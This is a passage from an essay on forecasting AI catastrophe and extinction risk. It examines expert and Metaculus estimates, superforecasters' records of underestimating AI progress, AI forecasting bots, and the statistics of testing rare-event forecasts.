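| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid scenario resembles AGI arriving before 2030, in which case Metaculus forecasters put existential risk at 50%. LEAP's experts put the risk at 10%, but they also thought the speed of AI progress mattered a great deal.

The risk from causes other than AI seems to be about the same under rapid and slow progress, which suggests that the extra risk under rapid progress doesn't come only from attributing more disasters to AI. Under rapid progress, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause is 15%, which leaves about 5% after subtracting the risk from AI. Under slow progress, the experts attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If that share amounts to 2%, the total is just under 7%, which also leaves about 5% for other causes.

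That still doesn't show that speed causes the danger. Alexander gives the example of a forecast that the economy will do badly if the Democrats win the next election. The forecast could be correct because a bad economy makes voters turn against the Republicans, even if the Democrats do no harm.

A race between countries could play the same role for AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a race. With a race, progress is rapid nine times in ten, and without one it is rapid one time in ten. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 11% with a race, because everyone cuts corners, and 1% without, and that speed itself makes no difference. Then

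Risk if progress is rapid: 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%

Risk if progress is slow: 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

These are LEAP's figures for 2100, and in this world a law that slowed AI down without ending the race would save nobody.

The scenarios also differ in how capable AI is by 2030. Part of the 10% may come from reaching the fast scenario's level of capability, in which case reaching it slowly would only postpone that risk. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, but the medians don't show how much of the eight-point gap they attribute to speed itself.

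A better test would ask for the risk under slow and rapid progress, each with and without a race. Alexander notes that covering every combination of ten such yes-or-no conditions would require over a thousand forecasts, which is absurd to ask of people but only moderately expensive with AI forecasters. Nobody has shown that this works. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying it on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

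### The date of the last death

Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) is a question about when the last human will die. In March 2025 the median forecast was November 2045, with 67 forecasters. That date assumes extinction happens and doesn't indicate how likely it is, so it would be the same if every forecaster thought the chance was one in a million. A headline such as "forecasters expect AI to kill everyone by 2045" would misreport the forecast.

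The forecast dates don't give the probability of AI extinction, which has to come from another source. The quartiles were 2033 and 2089, so someone who accepts those dates and puts AI extinction before 2300 at 2% should put it at 0.5% by early 2033, 1% by the median date of late 2045 and 1.5% by 2089. For someone who starts at 20%, each figure is ten times as high.

The median date can also move earlier when the risk falls. Suppose the risk of AI extinction is 2% before 2050 and another 2% between 2050 and 2300, so the median date, if extinction happens, is 2050. If a treaty removes the later risk, the median moves to before 2050, although the total risk has halved.

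The later dates are unstable because there are so few forecasters. The upper quartile on Metaculus was 2101 with 66 forecasters and 2089 with 67.

Metaculus has a similar question about when an AI catastrophe will happen if one happens this century. In about December 2024, 161 forecasters gave a median of June 2036, with quartiles in July 2029 and January 2051. This means that, if a catastrophe happens this century, they saw about a 75% chance of it happening by about 2050. LEAP's overall medians of 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 imply only a 40% chance.

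The median date for general AI was then January 2032, about four years before the catastrophe date. That gap is not the expected delay between AGI and a catastrophe, because the catastrophe date covers only futures in which AI causes one. If early AGI is more dangerous, AGI tends to come earlier in those futures than in general. In the worked example, which uses the June 2026 dates, AGI has a 30% chance of arriving before 2030, but those early arrivals account for 49% of the risk.

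## Deciding how much a short-term track record proves

Metaculus forecasters, superforecasters and, more recently, AI systems all have good records on questions that settled within months. Trusting their catastrophe forecasts for that reason assumes that their accuracy extends to questions about AI, events decades away and events that almost never happen. A forecaster could be accurate on one of these kinds of question and not the others, and a forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 involves all three.

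### From questions in general to questions about AI

The Metaculus community prediction is hard to beat on the site's usual questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, it has ranked in the top ten on the global leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.108, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Manifold's prices are also well calibrated overall, but prices that are accurate on average can still be poorly calibrated on a particular subject.

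AI looks like a weak subject for Metaculus. In an older analysis of 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus found that its community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 (lower is better). Critics had called its record on such questions "near chance", and Metaculus replied that 0.207 is well below 0.25, the score a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

But 50% is an easy baseline to beat. About 30% of Metaculus questions resolve YES, so someone who entered 30% on every question without reading them would score about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If AI questions resolve YES about as often as the rest, the crowd barely did better than that.

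Metaculus had a stronger defense. In a simulation that assumed the crowd's forecasts were perfectly calibrated, they scored worse than the actual 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the crowd may have been well calibrated on questions that were hard to predict. It also did much better on 88 questions whose answer was a date or quantity, scoring 0.096 on a similar scale, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly.

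The errors may also be systematic. A researcher at Open Philanthropy studied an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI that offered cash prizes, and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. They had overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

### The 2022 tournament, scored

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

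| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did. Both overestimated progress in green technology, experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

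In both fields, superforecasters expected less change than experts did, which made them more accurate about hydrogen and less accurate about AI. This looks more like a general tendency to expect slow change than a problem specific to computers. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Expecting little change works well on short-run questions. Individual participants failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change at all, or another that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm. The no-change algorithm would give human extinction a probability of zero, and that forecast would be correct every year until an extinction happened.

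The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether the tournament's more accurate participants saw more or less danger, by comparing participants' scores on the settled questions with their forecasts of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results give no reason to expect the most accurate quarter of participants to give a higher or lower estimate of extinction risk than participants overall.

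Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, so a weak relationship between skill and views on extinction could exist without showing up. Many of the questions also didn't separate the two sides well, because people who disagreed about extinction often expected the same things to happen by 2025. Still, neither side can use this record to claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a similar result from a much more worried group. Its 421 survey respondents were mostly readers of an AI newsletter and followers of the same group on social media. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as extinction. Respondents who expected this level of AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the survey's questions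 as those who expected it later.

This group didn't consistently underestimate AI either. Its median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Its forecast was too high on a test of fixing software (88% against an actual 80.9%) and too low on one of cybersecurity (62% against 82%). Its largest error was on revenue. It expected three leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025, and they had $30.4 billion.

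### One miss and a run of misses

Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. In September, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these problems, about the equations for fluid flow.

A forecaster who gives 5% to twenty unrelated events should expect one of them to happen. People also write about the one that happens and forget the ones that don't, so a famous miss is weaker evidence against the forecaster than it seems.

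Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a group of forecasters is well calibrated on AI. She thinks the only alternative is that the group underestimates AI so badly that events it puts at 5% happen 30% of the time. A 5% event is six times as likely to happen on the second theory as on the first, so her confidence in the group should fall from 90% to 60% after one such event, to 20% after two and to 4% after three. Each 5% event that doesn't happen restores some confidence, and it takes about six of them to offset one that does.

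Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
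| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

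Specialists did badly on mathematics too. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve something like a Millennium problem until about 2054. Todd himself gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

These misses are not independent, because a single unexpected acceleration would make all of them happen together. The four tournament results show how much this matters. If we treat the superforecasters as one person and the four results as unrelated, the chance she gave to all of them happening was

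0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003

or about 1 in 32,000. For the experts it was about 1 in 500. But if the same advances in AI produced all four results, the superforecasters' joint probability could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four. That is still a bad result for them, though it is closer to one serious miss than to four.

Counting years instead of questions reduces this problem. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. If an unbiased forecaster is equally likely to be too high or too low in any year, she has a 1 in 16 chance of being too low four years running. That would be fairly strong evidence of bias, but much weaker than a 1 in 32,000 chance would be.

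Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is a problem. Todd also chose which forecasts to review, and he had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he isn't a neutral judge. But the tournament's organizers selected their questions in 2022, before anyone knew the answers, and the AI errors went in the same direction. It is therefore reasonable to adjust superforecasters' estimates of AI capabilities upward, regardless of their record on elections.

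### Telling a 1% forecaster from a 3% forecaster

Suppose two people answer the same questions about unlikely events, and one always says 1% while the other always says 3%. Each event that doesn't happen favors the first person by a factor of 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, while each event that does happen favors the second by a factor of 3.

The evidence would favor the 1% forecaster by 20 to 1 only if 147 questions in a row settled without an event. Even if she is right, the chance of such a run is only 0.99^147, or 23%.

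It is better to fix the number of questions in advance. With 520 independent questions, we should see about 5 events if the true rate is 1% and about 16 if it is 3%. If we side with the 3% forecaster whenever there are at least 10 events, we will pick the wrong forecaster only about one time in twenty, whichever of them is right. With many fewer questions, we would make more mistakes.

Testing less extreme forecasts also takes large samples. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that it takes many questions to distinguish a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% one. By the same one-in-twenty standard, it takes about 240. Metaculus's entire analysis of yes-or-no AI questions covered 64.

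Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to write 1,499 questions and settle them a few months later, so a test with 520 questions is now realistic. But only a small fraction of their questions had a forecast below 2% or above 98%. A forecaster can do very well on a set like that, and we still won't know whether her 1% should have been 3% or 0.1%.

Nobody would be left to record an extinction, so extinction can't provide any of the events this test has to count. If people survive, a question about extinction by 2100 can resolve NO only once, which would favor the 1% forecaster over the 3% forecaster by a factor of 1.02.

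Asking the question every year wouldn't help. If both people spread their risk over the years until 2100, each yearly NO would slightly favor the first person, and all the NOs together would favor her by the same factor of 1.02.

Forecasts of other rare events, such as dam failures or coups, could show whether someone handles small probabilities well. But a person might forecast those events well and still be wrong about what an advanced AI would do. Questions about smaller AI disasters are closer to the subject, but there are few of them, and the largest disasters may not follow the same pattern.

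### AI forecasters and questions that settle within weeks

The newest track records belong to AI systems. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters on questions about data series, such as share prices, and on questions from sites such as Metaculus and Manifold. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the questions from forecasting sites.

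The comparison is less direct than it sounds, because the superforecasters last gave forecasts for it in 2024 and the institute extrapolates from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that they also worked largely alone and updated very little, although much of their accuracy comes from discussion and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in defending their accuracy. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

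It is also unclear how much of their own judgment the AI systems contribute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that systems in the tournament receive the current market forecast along with each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August did worse than the market forecast, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If an AI system stays close to the market price on a question about extinction, its forecast gives readers little information beyond that price.

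Metaculus runs a stricter contest, in which the bots can't see the professional forecasters' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is like giving the correct answer 61% when the bots give it 50%, and a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.1%. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

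On August 20, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) cautions that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. He works with one of the companies that build the bots, and a year earlier he had written that bots couldn't compete with the best humans.

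These results are impressive, but they come from questions that settle quickly. Every question in the spring contest between professionals and bots settled between January and May, including one on how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A new system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it enters.

A forecasting method that works over a few months may fail over several decades. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible advice for forecasting quarterly car deliveries, and two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring bot tournament resolved NO. But it may be less reliable over 74 years because the world has time to change a great deal.

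Metaculus's record is less certain for forecasts made a few years ahead. In an older set of its track-record figures, the community prediction's average Brier score across all subjects was 0.112 a month before questions resolved, 0.145 a year before and 0.133 three years before. Five years before, it was 0.278, worse than answering 50% every time, but that figure covers only eight questions. On AI, the score was 0.205 a month before and 0.254 a year before, the latter based on 13 questions. These samples are too small to show how quickly accuracy fades, and they all cover periods far shorter than the 74 years between 2026 and 2100.

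### From underestimating progress to underestimating danger

A forecaster who misjudges how fast AI improves can still be right about how dangerous it is. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who underestimated AI's chance of solving a famous math problem may have a good sense of how slowly companies change or how governments respond to accidents.

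The Epoch AI survey provides some contrary evidence. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Many respondents had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without expertise. Respondents did better on cybersecurity and on models acting autonomously, giving 60% and 65% to increases in those ratings, which also happened. These ratings describe what a model could help someone do, so they are more closely related to danger than a math score is, but a higher rating is still far from a catastrophe.

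Forecasters who believe faster AI progress is more dangerous should raise their risk estimates when they learn that they underestimated progress. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Someone who accepts those figures and moves 40 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress should add 0.40 × 8, or 3.2 percentage points, to her overall risk estimate. That would more than double an estimate of 3%, but it is only about a third of the gap between superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament.

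A good record is still better than none. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant in that tournament, which would put the average member of the public at about the third percentile of participants. A person with no record may not know how to turn evidence into a probability, so it makes sense to prefer forecasters who have shown that they can. The tournament's results also support using a group's median forecast instead of one impressive individual's. But a median only removes errors that differ from person to person, so if most of the group underestimates AI, the median will too.

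More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, so the result will favor the experts by a factor of nine if he does and the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 if he doesn't. Either result would be evidence about which group better understood the pace of AI, but the two groups could still disagree about whether AGI will kill anyone.
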